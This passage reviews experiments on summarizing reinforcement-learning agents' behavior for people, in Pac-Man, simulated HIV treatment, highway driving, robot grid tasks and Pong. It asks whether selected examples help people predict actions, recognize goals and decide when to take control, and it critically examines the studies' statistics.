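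In computer simulations, each viewer model generally reconstructed the policy best from the summaries made for it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) report in a shorter paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, that the effect of a mismatch depended on the task. On a board of tiles, neither model could reconstruct the policy well from the other's summary. In a small Pac-Man game and a simulation of HIV treatment, some summaries worked fairly well for both.

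### Patients and colored tiles

The experiment with 147 people used two of these tasks. In the HIV task, the agent gave the patient one of two drugs, both or neither, based on six blood measurements shown as colored bars. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help. In the other task, the agent moved on a board of 81 tiles in five colors, each worth a different reward between −100 and 100. Participants could look at the summary while they predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

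| Task | Summary | People's accuracy | Right out of nine | Right by guessing | Matched computer viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | IL | 0.45 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6 (0.67) |
| HIV treatment | IRL | 0.33 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 7 (0.78) |
| Colored tiles | IL | 0.38 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 7 (0.78) |
| Colored tiles | IRL | 0.37 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 9 (1.00) |

In the HIV task, people answered about one more question out of nine correctly with the IL summary than with the IRL summary (p < 0.001). Lage and colleagues report that when participants wrote about their reasoning afterwards, 78% described some form of copying, usually looking for the most similar chart, and only one person described reasoning about what a treatment was meant to achieve. This fits the result, because people who copied would be expected to do better with a summary made for copying.

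Factors other than the match between summary and viewer could also explain the result. The IL summary showed 12 separate patient states, while the IRL summary showed four sequences of three consecutive states. Consecutive states probably look alike, which would have left people with the IRL summary fewer distinct charts to compare with a new one. Everyone in a group also saw the same summary, so the result may depend on the particular states chosen.

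The choice of test questions probably also enlarged the difference. Lage and colleagues deliberately picked summaries and questions for which a mismatch hurt the computer viewers. The IL program scored 0.89 with the IL summary and 0.76 with the IRL summary over all the HIV states outside the summary, but 0.67 and 0.33 on the nine questions that people answered. This is a reasonable way to test whether people are sensitive to the match at all, but the gain of 12 percentage points is probably larger than it would be over a typical set of states.

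On the board of tiles, the two summaries led to almost the same accuracy (p = 0.24), and people's reasoning varied more. About 27% of participants described a goal. One wrote, "I chose the simplest path to get to a blue square". Another 15% described copying, and the rest were too vague to classify. Those who described a goal got 66% of their nine predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described copying.

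This 39-point gap is far larger than any difference between summaries in the experiment. But it comes from only 20 people who inferred a goal and 11 who copied, and the experiment did not assign them to either approach. More attentive participants may have been better at both finding the goal and describing it. Still, the comparison suggests that accuracy on this board depends mostly on whether a viewer realizes that the agent is heading for blue tiles. Among those who realized this, the type of summary made no difference to accuracy. A sentence naming the goal might have helped the others more than a better selection of examples, but the experiment did not test this.

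People did much worse than the matched computer viewers, partly because they looked at different features. The researchers told participants that the agent considered only the colors of the tiles, yet some thought it was trying to reach the center of the screen. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts, and others compared the height of single bars. These habits can also help. In the tile task, people scored 0.37 to 0.38, while computer viewers with the wrong summary scored 0.11 to 0.22.

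People did better than chance in all four conditions. But the experiment lacked a group that saw either random examples or no summary, so it can't show how much of their success came from how the examples were selected.

### What will this car do in traffic?

The 2017 driving study used only IRL viewers but included random examples. A simulated car traveled in the middle lane of a three-lane highway and met one other car. Its reward combined five features, including its distance from the other car, changes of speed and progress toward its goal. The weights made the car not overly cautious about keeping its distance. After watching some examples, participants saw six new traffic scenes with four possible paths in each and picked the path that best matched the car's driving style. They were therefore predicting a whole maneuver rather than a single action, and guessing would give 1.5 correct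 answers out of six on average.

Huang and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. A correct answer added that rating to the participant's score, and a wrong answer subtracted it. The score therefore penalizes confident mistakes, which matter when someone relies on a prediction in traffic. Because the statistical tests use this combined score, a better result may reflect more correct answers, confidence that better matched whether answers were right, or both.

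The simplest model in the study is a perfect IRL viewer, which rejects any reward weights under which the observed path would not be the best possible one. A single example was enough for this viewer, because every other set of weights the researchers considered would have led to at least a slightly different path. People cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues built five approximate viewers that tolerate some mismatch between the observed path and the expected one. These viewers differed in how they measured similarity (by reward, physical distance or general strategy) and in whether a poor match ruled out a set of weights or only made it less likely.

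The analysis of these six conditions covers 161 people who passed an attention check. The best approximate viewer measured similarity by physical distance and ruled out weights that fitted poorly. People who saw the examples chosen for it did better than those who saw the perfect viewer's single example (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked it as the best of five versions using the same results, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Most of the other versions did little better than the perfect viewer. The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03), so it doesn't explain the differences.

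For the random condition, the team recruited another group, 28 of whom passed the check. They watched the car in eight randomly drawn scenes. To avoid a lucky or unlucky draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with the median informativeness. People did somewhat better with the best designed set of examples than with the random scenes, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The perfect viewer's single example appeared to be worse than the random scenes.

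An example can make predictions worse if it shows one of the agent's habits without the circumstances in which the agent does the opposite. Huang and colleagues found this when they looked at where people went wrong. Participants who had seen the car speed up and merge in front of another car, but had never seen it slow down and merge behind, tended to assume that it always merged in front. On a test where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all.

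The researchers revised the method so that the examples covered all the strategies, and tested it on new participants, of whom 53 passed the check. Examples that combined the best viewer model with full coverage now did significantly better than the random scenes (p = 0.049), but random scenes with full coverage did not (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that the viewer model and full coverage are both useful, but acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of comparisons. With a correction, 0.049 would no longer count as significant.

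Only one of the two conditions beat the random scenes, but this doesn't show that the two differ from each other, so the contribution of the viewer model remains uncertain. The paper also gives p = 0.07 for the overall effect of coverage, while the test statistic beside it (F = 1.82) corresponds to about 0.18. The best support for coverage comes from the earlier groups, where people did better on the kinds of scene for which they had seen helpful examples, with a correlation of 0.83. But the idea came from that correlation, and the later experiment confirmed it only weakly.

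### How much will a robot pay to avoid mud?

A group at Carnegie Mellon University has run the longest series of experiments on this question. In one of its tasks, a robot delivers a package across a grid with patches of mud. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for each patch of mud. The viewer knows that steps and mud both lose points, but not how many. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch, the viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for a step. If the robot later goes through a patch because the detour would take four extra steps, the penalty for mud is at most four times the penalty for a step. The two demonstrations narrow the range to between two and four times. A demonstration is more informative by this measure if it leaves fewer possible combinations of penalties, or reward weights.

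Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more informative demonstrations also teach people more. Participants learned how each of three grid games worked and watched a few demonstrations. Then, in six new layouts per game, they steered the robot along the route they expected it to take. An answer counted as correct only if the route earned the highest possible reward, so one wrong turn made the whole answer wrong.

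A follow-up, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), chose demonstrations based on what the viewer would already believe. The program tracks the reward weights the viewer might still consider possible, simulates the route each would suggest, and picks the demonstration that differs most informatively from those routes. After the two-step detour, for example, a viewer may expect the robot to always avoid mud, so showing it driving through some is useful. The earlier method used only alternative routes that differed from the robot's own by a single action, many of which few people would think of.

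The table gives the share of correct routes, with the result for the demonstrations named first on the left.

| Experiment | Demonstrations compared | All tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 54 people | Most informative / least informative | 0.61 / 0.67 (not significant) | No clear difference |
| 2021, another 108 people | Highly informative only / from easy to hard | No significant difference | 0.46 / 0.34 |
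| 2021, the same 108 people | Visually simple / cluttered | No significant difference | 0.45 / 0.31 |
| 2022, 212 people | Contrary to expectation / earlier method | No significant difference | 0.44 / 0.37 |

None of the four comparisons produced a significant difference over all tests. The most informative demonstrations, which would be ideal for a perfect IRL viewer, did not help people more than the least informative ones, and people rated these ideal demonstrations as the least informative. Lee and colleagues suspect that two or three dense examples were too much to take in at once. An easy-to-hard order, the obvious remedy, made no difference either, since people did equally well when they saw the same demonstrations in reverse.

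Benefits are easier to find on hard tests, but they need some qualification. The gain from visual simplicity has the strongest statistical support (p < 0.001), but the comparison group saw demonstrations that the researchers had made as cluttered and disconnected as possible. Ordinary demonstrations would probably fall between the simple and cluttered ones. The other two differences are borderline (p = 0.05 and p = 0.048).

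In the 2022 experiment, people who had seen the demonstrations that went against expectation did better on hard tests but worse on easy ones. They got 83% of the easy tests right, compared with 90% for the earlier method (p = 0.002). They also reported more mental effort, watched the demonstrations more often and took longer to answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. The best selection of demonstrations therefore depends on which predictions a person has to make. A few more errors on simple routes might be acceptable to someone who has to foresee unusual detours, but not to a coworker who only needs to stay out of the robot's way.

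The difficulty of a test affected people's accuracy far more than the choice of demonstrations did. In the 2021 experiments, people correctly predicted 89% of the easy routes, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. An easy route is one that the robot would take under many different reward weights, so a person can predict it with only a rough idea of the robot's actual weights. People may have guessed some of the easy routes without needing the demonstrations, since almost any robot would take a short path around obvious obstacles.

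Participants' comments again mixed copying and inference. In the first 2021 experiment, which showed two or three demonstrations per game, the coders classified 32% of the relevant comments as inference (IRL) and 27% as copying (IL). In the second, which showed five, they classified 68% as inference and 12% as copying. People may shift from copying to inference as they become more familiar with a task, which would also fit the preference for copying in the disguised HIV task. But the evidence is thin, with about 47 comments. The tutorials also told participants which features carried rewards, which may have led them to look for the weights.

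In the table, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations did better on hard tests than those who progressed from easy examples to hard ones. Copying could also explain this odd result. Informative demonstrations and hard tests both involve a close choice between two routes, so a viewer who copies would benefit from having seen more of these demonstrations.

### Demonstrations with tests and feedback

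All of these methods choose the examples in advance and cannot detect when a viewer has misunderstood one. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests during the teaching. Its program keeps many guesses about what the viewer believes and updates them after every demonstration and answer. If someone sends the robot on a long detour around mud that it would have crossed, the program shows the correct route, gives another demonstration of the same point and asks a new question.

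The researchers recruited 206 people and kept 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations, another also took tests and received corrections, and the third got the full program, with additional demonstrations and repeated tests. All groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, 11 in the delivery game and 22 in a harder game with a skateboard. The final tests measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's predicted route would earn than the robot's best route.

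Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 43% lower, at 0.24, with the full program (p = 0.027). The group with tests and corrections but no additional demonstrations averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard game, where the full program reduced regret from 0.62 to 0.33. The simpler delivery game left less room for improvement.

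This is a clearer gain than the same researchers had achieved by changing the selection of demonstrations, and it did not depend on showing people more material. Part of it may come from practice, because people in the full program had predicted routes and received corrections before the final tests, while those who saw only demonstrations had not. The result is therefore better evidence about interactive lessons than about fixed summaries, though for someone who wants people to predict a robot well, it matters little whether the gain comes from practice or from better-chosen examples.

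Participants did not notice the improvement. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between the groups (p = 0.41). In the skateboard game, people who received corrections without further demonstrations found the teaching less usable than people who had only watched. Some of them wrote that they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

Lee and colleagues also point to a simpler kind of interaction, which Qian and Unhelkar studied in 2022, where people could ask to see particular demonstrations. Results were best when the viewer chose some of the examples and the program chose others. Letting people make requests might help with the problem in the driving study, since a person who has seen a car merge in front of others could ask whether it ever merges behind them.

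### Video clips, data and newer selection methods

The experiments so far mostly used single states or short routes on simple boards. *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson's master's thesis at Washington State University, used agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. Pierson modified HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to produce video summaries and collect data on how the agents interacted with the game, then compared the videos with an explanation built from these data. Each of the 232 participants received the video, the data-based explanation or both. They were asked to predict two agents' next moves, identify the areas that mattered to the agents, recognize risks and judge the agents' overall ability.

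The data-based explanations led to more correct answers overall than the video clips chosen by a diversity-based algorithm. This result combines all the types of question, and Pierson's abstract gives no separate score for predicting the next move. According to the abstract, how helpful each explanation was depended on the context, so the overall advantage may not hold for prediction. Every group received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether the videos were better than no explanation. As in the experiments with robots, people's trust in their assessments did not directly correspond to how well they did.

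*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) extends the computer models of the viewer. One of its scoring rules favors examples from which a program that imitates the agent can best predict its actions in unseen states. The paper hypothesizes that people may read a summary in a similar way. Results from the HIV task support this, but those from the colored tiles do not, so a rule based on imitation will probably suit some tasks better than others.

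In *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein present a Bayesian method for choosing examples. A Bayesian IRL viewer assigns a probability to each possible reward and revises it after every example, like some of the approximate viewers in the driving study. The reported measures include policy loss, which is how much worse a reconstructed policy performs than the true one. A computer can calculate this without any participants. The gap between people and computer viewers in the HIV and tile tasks shows that a low loss does not mean people would predict the agent well.

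## Do summaries help people work out what an agent is pursuing?

In two Pac-Man experiments, people who watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV were better at naming what an agent was pursuing than people who watched random clips. A third experiment, on a simulated highway, found no detectable difference between selected and random clips.

Goals are worth testing because they carry over to situations that a summary leaves out. Someone who knows that Pac-Man is pursuing power pills can look for the nearest one to predict its turn at a new junction, which is more useful than knowing only that it turned left at the last one. On the board of colored tiles, people who described a goal predicted better than those who copied.

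### How researchers decide what an agent wants

Researchers set an agent's goal through the rewards they train it on. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained three agents on different rewards in the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. The regular agent learned from the game's ordinary points. The power-pill agent earned a reward only for eating power pills. The ghost-fearing agent learned from ordinary points but received a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

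Participants watched a summary of each agent and described its strategy in their own words. They also picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to the strategy from a list of six: Pac-Man, power pills, normal pills, ghosts, blue (edible) ghosts and cherries. Two of the researchers set the scoring rules before the study began. Participants gained 1 point for each object connected to the agent's goal, lost 1 point for each unrelated object, and lost half a point for each object that brought rewards but that the agent did not focus on. For the power-pill agent, power pills and Pac-Man each earned a point, and any other object lost one.

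Fixing the scoring scheme in advance was good practice, but the scheme doesn't measure only how well people understood the agents' goals. Pac-Man counted as a correct answer for every agent, because the agents took most of their information from the area around it. A person could earn that point without knowing what the agent was pursuing. The scoring of the written descriptions also overlapped. The ghost-fearing agent's list of ideas that earned points was the regular agent's list plus avoiding ghosts, so someone could score fairly well on both without noticing any difference. Huber and colleagues concede that an agent's true reasoning is not available for comparison, and that an agent trained to eat power pills may not attend to them as a person would.

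### Selected and random clips in Pac-Man

The experiment divided 133 crowd workers into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries and two watched random ones. In each pair, one group saw the clips with a green overlay on the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. The overlay did not significantly improve any score. Every summary had five clips, each showing a chosen state with the ten states before and after it. The researchers made ten random summaries and spread them among the participants. They also blacked out the on-screen score.

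Huber and colleagues measured importance by the gap between the best and second-best actions. Two of the three agents clearly neglected some of the game's nine actions, and the Q-values of neglected actions can be arbitrarily low.

| Measure | Overlay | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object score, all three agents | No | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.008 |
| Object score, all three agents | Yes | 0.73 | 2.55 | 0.00003 |
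| Correct choice of the better agent | No | 54% | 70% | 0.014 |
| Correct choice of the better agent | Yes | 65% | 71% | 0.180 |
| Satisfaction after the strategy task (1 to 5) | No | 3.17 | 3.63 | 0.021 |
| Satisfaction after the strategy task (1 to 5) | Yes | 3.12 | 3.52 | 0.035 |

The p-values appear to be one-sided, but both differences in the object score would still be significant if the p-values were doubled. This is good evidence that the selection helped. Without the overlay, the gain amounts to one more correct object, or one fewer wrong one, across all three agents. Even with selected clips, people averaged less than one point per agent, while a perfect answer for the power-pill agent was worth two. They understood the agents' strategies better than the other groups did, but incompletely.

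People who saw selected clips also named the agents' specific goals more often, both when picking objects and when answering in their own words. One participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" This result matters more than the total score because it excludes the easy point for picking Pac-Man, but Huber and colleagues report only a count, without a significance test.

In the second task, people chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf, as in Amir and Amir's experiments. With random clips and no overlay, they chose correctly 54% of the time, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing (confidence interval 45% to 64%). Selected clips raised this to 70%, extending Amir and Amir's finding to neural-network agents that learned from raw screen images. The benefit was not clear with the overlay, where the two groups differed by only six points.

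After the strategy task, people were more satisfied with the selected clips, though the difference between the groups with the overlay would no longer be significant in a two-sided test. After people chose between agents, their satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, although one group had chosen noticeably better than another.

The group that saw selected clips without an overlay gave more answers without a proper justification than any other group, an average of 0.66 over the three agents against 0.38 in the next highest group. Huber and colleagues treat this as a chance observation, and it did not recur in the second task. It may mean nothing, or people may be able to pick up a goal from a clip without being able to explain how, which would affect how much a correct answer shows.

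Later work has tended to build on HIGHLIGHTS-DIV without testing it again. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used agents that hunt blue ghosts, seek power pills or avoid ghosts, and compared two methods of altering an image so that the agent would act differently. Both methods started from the same states, which HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had chosen, so the comparison cannot show whether that choice helped.

### Where the choice of clips mattered

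Septon and colleagues ran two similarly designed experiments, one in a highway environment and one in Pac-Man. In each, two groups saw states selected by HIGHLIGHTS and the other two saw random states. One group in each pair watched video clips, and the other saw still images with a bar chart that broke down the agent's Q-values by type of reward. After screening, 127 people remained in the highway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study.

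The highway study used four cars with different rewards:

| Car | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Participants compared the rewards two at a time. They might have to decide whether a car was rewarded more for speed, more for being in the right-hand lane, or equally for both. The Pac-Man questions had the same form and were about normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts. Such questions are easier to mark than written descriptions, and they are a more exact test because participants have to rank the agent's goals as well as notice them. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

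In Pac-Man, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips ranked the goals significantly better than those who watched random clips (p = 0.002). On the highway, the two groups did not differ significantly. The bar charts helped in both domains. People who saw them on randomly chosen states did better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips (p = 0.017 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pac-Man). Once people had the charts, the choice of states made no significant difference overall in either domain.

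Septon and colleagues suggest two explanations for the limited benefit of HIGHLIGHTS. The first is that the charts suited the task so well that it hardly mattered which states the summary showed. This is plausible for the groups that had charts, since the charts nearly showed the answer, but it can't explain why the two video groups on the highway did equally well. The second, which applies to the highway, is that the environment allows few differences in behavior. The rewards in the table fit this, since two of the four cars valued the right-hand lane most.

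The visibility of the goals probably also played a part. Almost any clip shows a car's lane and speed, but ghosts turn blue only for a short time after Pac-Man eats a power pill, so a random clip can easily miss them. The highway viewers also saw eight clips, while the Pac-Man viewers saw five. Eight clips of 21 states each contain 168 states, and a full highway run lasts at most 80 steps, so even the random summaries showed about as much driving as two full runs.

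But the two experiments also differed in how HIGHLIGHTS chose its clips. For Pac-Man, the researchers used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and the gap between the best and second-best actions. For the highway, they used the original gap between the best and worst actions and describe no diversity rule. A car that crashes loses 3 points and all its future rewards, so that gap is likely to be largest when one of the actions would cause a crash. All four cars have reason to avoid crashes, so a clip of a car avoiding one reveals little about whether it prefers speed or the right-hand lane. A different selection rule might have worked better on the same highway, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from the domain and how much from the selection rule.

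### When two goals are close

Septon and colleagues looked separately at cases where an agent's preferences were hard to tell apart. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of these cases.

| Agent | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Random states with chart | HIGHLIGHTS states with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious car | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Blue-ghost Pac-Man | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

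HIGHLIGHTS has the higher figure in every comparison, which Septon and colleagues take as a sign that it helps when the difference between preferences is small. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they picked these cases out of a larger set of results and the confidence intervals for the car overlap widely.

Neither video group reached the 33% expected from guessing on either agent, and even with the charts, people did not beat guessing on the blue-ghost agent. Random clips seem to have misled people about this agent, probably because they mostly showed it eating normal pills on its way through the maze. Fewer people made this mistake with the selected clips, but most still did not recognize the agent's preference.

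Viewers' wrong answers were partly due to the agent. Its reward formula gave blue ghosts 100 times the weight of normal pills, yet its Q-values for the two differed only slightly, presumably because the maze holds so many pills. A viewer who thought the agent valued both equally would have been marked wrong despite being nearly right about the agent.

Satisfaction did not rise as much as accuracy. In the highway environment, satisfaction ratings did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, the group shown random clips gave an average rating of 4.93 out of 7, while the other three groups averaged between 5.34 and 5.39, even though those with charts had been considerably more accurate than those with HIGHLIGHTS videos.

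In a follow-up, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) combined the reward breakdown with "contrastive highlights", a method meant to show the trade-offs between an agent's alternative actions. People did significantly better with both than with either alone. In the 2022 experiments, choosing states with HIGHLIGHTS had not significantly improved on the charts overall. Showing what the agent gave up may therefore reveal its preferences better than showing only what it did at important moments.

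### Recognizing a goal and predicting a move

Results from both Huber and colleagues and Septon and colleagues show that selected clips can help people recognize an agent's goals in Pac-Man. Neither group asked participants to predict an action, so the results don't show whether participants could predict what the agent would do at the next junction.

People can know an agent's next action and still not know its goal. In a study by Towers and colleagues, 100 people tried to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing in a game, using explanations that each concerned a single moment. Those who read a sentence describing the agent's next action identified the goal only 28.7% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. One move is compatible with too many goals. For instance, a step away from a ghost suits an agent that is trying to survive, but it may also suit one heading for a row of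 dots.

A short video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training raised accuracy to 53.0%. Accuracy was 34.9% with a description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, and 22.5% with an image of the parts of the screen that influenced its action. Of the three explanations, the video is most like a clip from a policy summary, but viewers saw only one clip at a time and the study had no randomly chosen videos for comparison. The video was the only explanation with which people were more often right when they felt more confident.

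The mistakes people made with the videos resemble those in the blue-ghost case. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, slightly more answers named energy pills and ghosts (46 out of 100) than dots (41). An agent that clears the maze of dots will pass energy pills too, so viewers have to work out which of the things it eats is its goal. More footage of the same kind may not be enough, because viewers need to see a situation where the agent has to give up one thing to get the other.

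People can also predict an action correctly while misunderstanding its purpose. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) assesses the two separately in written explanations. In one of its examples, an engineer in a rescue task moves south to get closer to a room full of rubble. An explanation that predicts this move but gives an unexplored room as the reason is correct about the action but not the intent. That mistake could lead to a wrong prediction if the two rooms were in different directions.

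A viewer can also know what an agent is pursuing and still mispredict what it will do. Knowing that an agent prefers power pills to normal pills doesn't tell a viewer how long a detour it will make for one. A viewer who knows the goal and assumes the agent plays well will predict a sensible route, but a badly trained agent may take another.

Testing the same people on both tasks would show how often these gaps occur. Huber and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Anderson and colleagues that did this, using attention overlays and reward breakdowns instead of selected clips. The overlays did not clearly help people predict actions and only marginally helped them describe the agent's strategy (p = 0.086), while the reward breakdowns significantly improved the descriptions.

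## Do summaries help people decide when to take control?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 60 people judged two driving policies. People who had seen the policies' critical states took control more often from the worse policy than from the better one, while people who had watched ordinary driving or random states did not. But seeing critical states also led people to take control less often from both policies, which is dangerous in situations where a policy fails. Later studies have tested other summaries and written descriptions, with mixed results.

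Supervisors can make two opposite errors. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) describes a safety driver who fails to take control because they wrongly expect the car to handle a dangerous situation, and another who panics and takes control needlessly when the car does something unexpected but safe. Higher trust makes needless takeovers rarer but missed failures more common. The aim is therefore appropriate trust, with people relying on the agent where it acts well and stepping in where it doesn't.

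### The argument for critical states

In their 2018 paper on critical states, Huang and colleagues compare the states that a policy treats as critical with those that its supervisor considers critical. They assume that the supervisor knows the task well. If she reviews the policy's critical states before using it, she may find three kinds of mistake. The policy may miss a critical state, such as a red light. It may treat a state as critical when it isn't, as when it makes slowing down essential although the car in front is far away. Or it may identify a critical state but take the wrong action in it.

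Any of these mistakes is a reason to reject the policy. If the supervisor finds none that is obvious and uses the policy, every situation she meets falls into one of three cases:

| Does the supervisor consider the state critical? | Does the policy? | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the policy alone, since its action hardly matters |
| Yes | Yes | Leave it alone, since she has seen and approved what it does in such states |
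| Yes | No | Take control at once |

Suppose a car's critical states include pedestrians on crosswalks but not pedestrians crossing elsewhere. A passenger who notices this can still ride in the car, but she knows to take over if someone steps into the road away from a crosswalk. A passenger who hasn't seen the critical states knows only that both situations are dangerous and may be tempted to take over in both.

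The argument is plausible, but it depends on people generalizing well from a few pictures. A policy that stops for one pedestrian may not stop for another half hidden by a van, although a supervisor would probably group the two together. A policy can also act correctly in a state that it doesn't rate as critical. A car might stop at every red light even though its policy rates driving on as only slightly worse. Taking over from that car would be unnecessary, but it is a sensible precaution for someone who can't know that the car will stop.

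### Pong with planted mistakes

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of mistake. They divided 72 crowd workers into six groups of about 12. Before learning anything about the policy, participants judged whether the choice of action was critical in each of six Pong positions. They agreed that it was critical in only two, where the ball had almost reached the policy's paddle.

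Five of the groups then each saw a small set of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One set was correct, and each of the others contained a single mistake: a missing critical state, a wrong action, a clearly false critical state or a mildly false one. The sixth group read only that the policy had a 95% win rate. Finally, everyone looked at the six positions again and answered yes or no when asked whether they would take control.

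People who saw the set with the wrong action trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They were also more likely to take control in one of the two critical positions (p = 0.05) and in another position that was only slightly critical (p < 0.01). The difference in the slightly critical position suggests that seeing one wrong action made people doubt the policy more generally.

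Missing and false critical states did not significantly change the ratings. People who saw sets with these errors tended to take control more often, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. The groups were also too small to reveal anything but a large effect. If six of 12 people in one group took control, 11 of 12 in another would have to do so for the researchers' t-test to give a p-value below 0.05.

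The weak result for missing states is a problem for the argument, because a state's absence from the summary should prompt a supervisor to step in. Huang and colleagues predicted that people who saw the set with a missing state would take control in only one of the two critical test positions. The set left out a situation in which the paddle had to move up immediately, so people should have taken control in the position that required such a move. They should not have done so in the other position, because they had seen the policy act correctly in a similar state. The reported tendency covers both positions, so it could reflect general unease about the policy. The set also seems to have held only one picture, which gives viewers little reason to draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

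Almost half the participants chose to take control even after seeing the policy act correctly in states similar to both critical positions. According to the argument for critical states, they should have left the policy alone. Participants who saw these states still tended to take control less often than people who knew only the win rate. But the study describes no penalty for taking control needlessly, and without one, someone who is confident at Pong has little reason to leave an important shot to the policy.

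### Two policies on the highway

The second study took critical states from two trained policies and compared them with other footage. Both policies steered a car past slower traffic in a simulator viewed from above. The researchers trained the better policy for 10,000 iterations and the worse one for 3,000. Their overall crash rates were similar, at one per 700 time steps for the better policy and one per 640 for the worse. But the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle.

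Sixty crowd workers learned about both policies from ten critical states per policy, a one-minute drive or a set of random states, depending on their group. The worse policy's critical states contained clues to its weakness, since at least two of those states were false and, on average, they showed simpler driving situations than the better policy's. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to take control in each of nine situations, seven of them critical.

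| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of the material on taking control, both policies together | F(2,57) = 5.57, p = 0.006 |
| Difference between the groups in how they treated the two policies | F(2,777) = 5.30, p = 0.005 |
| More control taken from the worse policy, critical-states group | p = 0.001 |
| More control taken from the worse policy, either other group | Not significant |
| Difference between the groups in how much they said they trusted the two policies | F(2,57) = 2.37, p = 0.1 |

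The random states make this a fairly demanding comparison. People who saw them reported about equal trust in the two policies, although one failed in situations the other could handle. People who watched the one-minute drives tended to rate the better policy higher, but less consistently than the critical-states group, and their decisions about taking control did not reflect this preference. The critical-states group also agreed more with the better policy's critical states than with the worse policy's (p = 0.01), so they probably noticed and used some of the clues in the pictures.

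The difference in stated trust pointed the same way but was not significant. Behavior may be a more sensitive measure than a rating, but the analysis also made a significant result easier to reach for behavior. Each of the 60 participants rated seven critical situations for two policies, which gives 840 ratings. The test statistic has 777 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the amount of independent information behind the result. This number implies that the test allowed for some people being more inclined to take control in general, but not for people differing in how strongly they reacted to the worse policy. If they did differ, the p-value of 0.005 is too small. The trust question had only one answer per person for each policy, so its test could not gain strength this way.

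Huang and colleagues wanted supervisors to know when to step in, but their study provides better evidence that critical states help people compare policies than that they help people choose when to intervene. The study defined appropriate trust as trusting the better policy more than the worse one, and its main test pooled the seven critical situations. A person who became suspicious of the worse policy and took over from it everywhere would therefore count as a success, even in situations that the policy handled well.

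### Better judgment or simply more trust?

People who saw critical states were less inclined to take control of either policy than people in the other two groups. Huang and colleagues present this as a benefit, because critical states increased trust and also helped people adjust it to the policy's quality. But greater trust is a benefit only if people would otherwise take control too often.

The two effects can conflict. Suppose a car faces 100 critical situations and would fail in ten of them. Before seeing a summary, its supervisor takes control 60 times and catches eight of the ten failures. After seeing the summary, she takes control 30 times and catches six. Her takeovers are now better targeted, since 20% of them prevent a failure, up from 13%, and the number of needless ones falls from 52 to 24. But she misses four failures instead of two. The summary has done harm overall if a missed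 failure is more than 14 times as bad as a needless takeover, as it surely is on a highway.

Some of the evidence suggests that the drop in interventions was benign. The Pong study suggests that people who know little about a policy take over too often. Both highway policies also handled many of the critical situations, so someone who took over less would often have been right. Interventions also fell more for the better policy than for the worse one, which is less worrying than a drop only for the worse one.

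On the other hand, Huang and colleagues report that people who had seen critical states took control less across all seven critical situations than people who had seen random states. The worse policy is known to fail in at least two of these situations. If the reduction also occurred in those two, people who had seen critical states were more likely to let the car fail there. The pooled test can't rule this out. A stronger analysis would have counted missed failures and needless takeovers separately for each policy and each kind of material.

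The result is harder to interpret because the worse policy crashed only about 9% more often than the better one. That gap alone would justify only a small difference in how often people take control. But the crash rates may understate the difference in skill. Both cars could steer but not brake, and the traffic ahead was slower, so no policy could avoid every crash. If a supervisor could have prevented crashes in the simple situations that only the worse policy failed to handle, a larger difference was reasonable.

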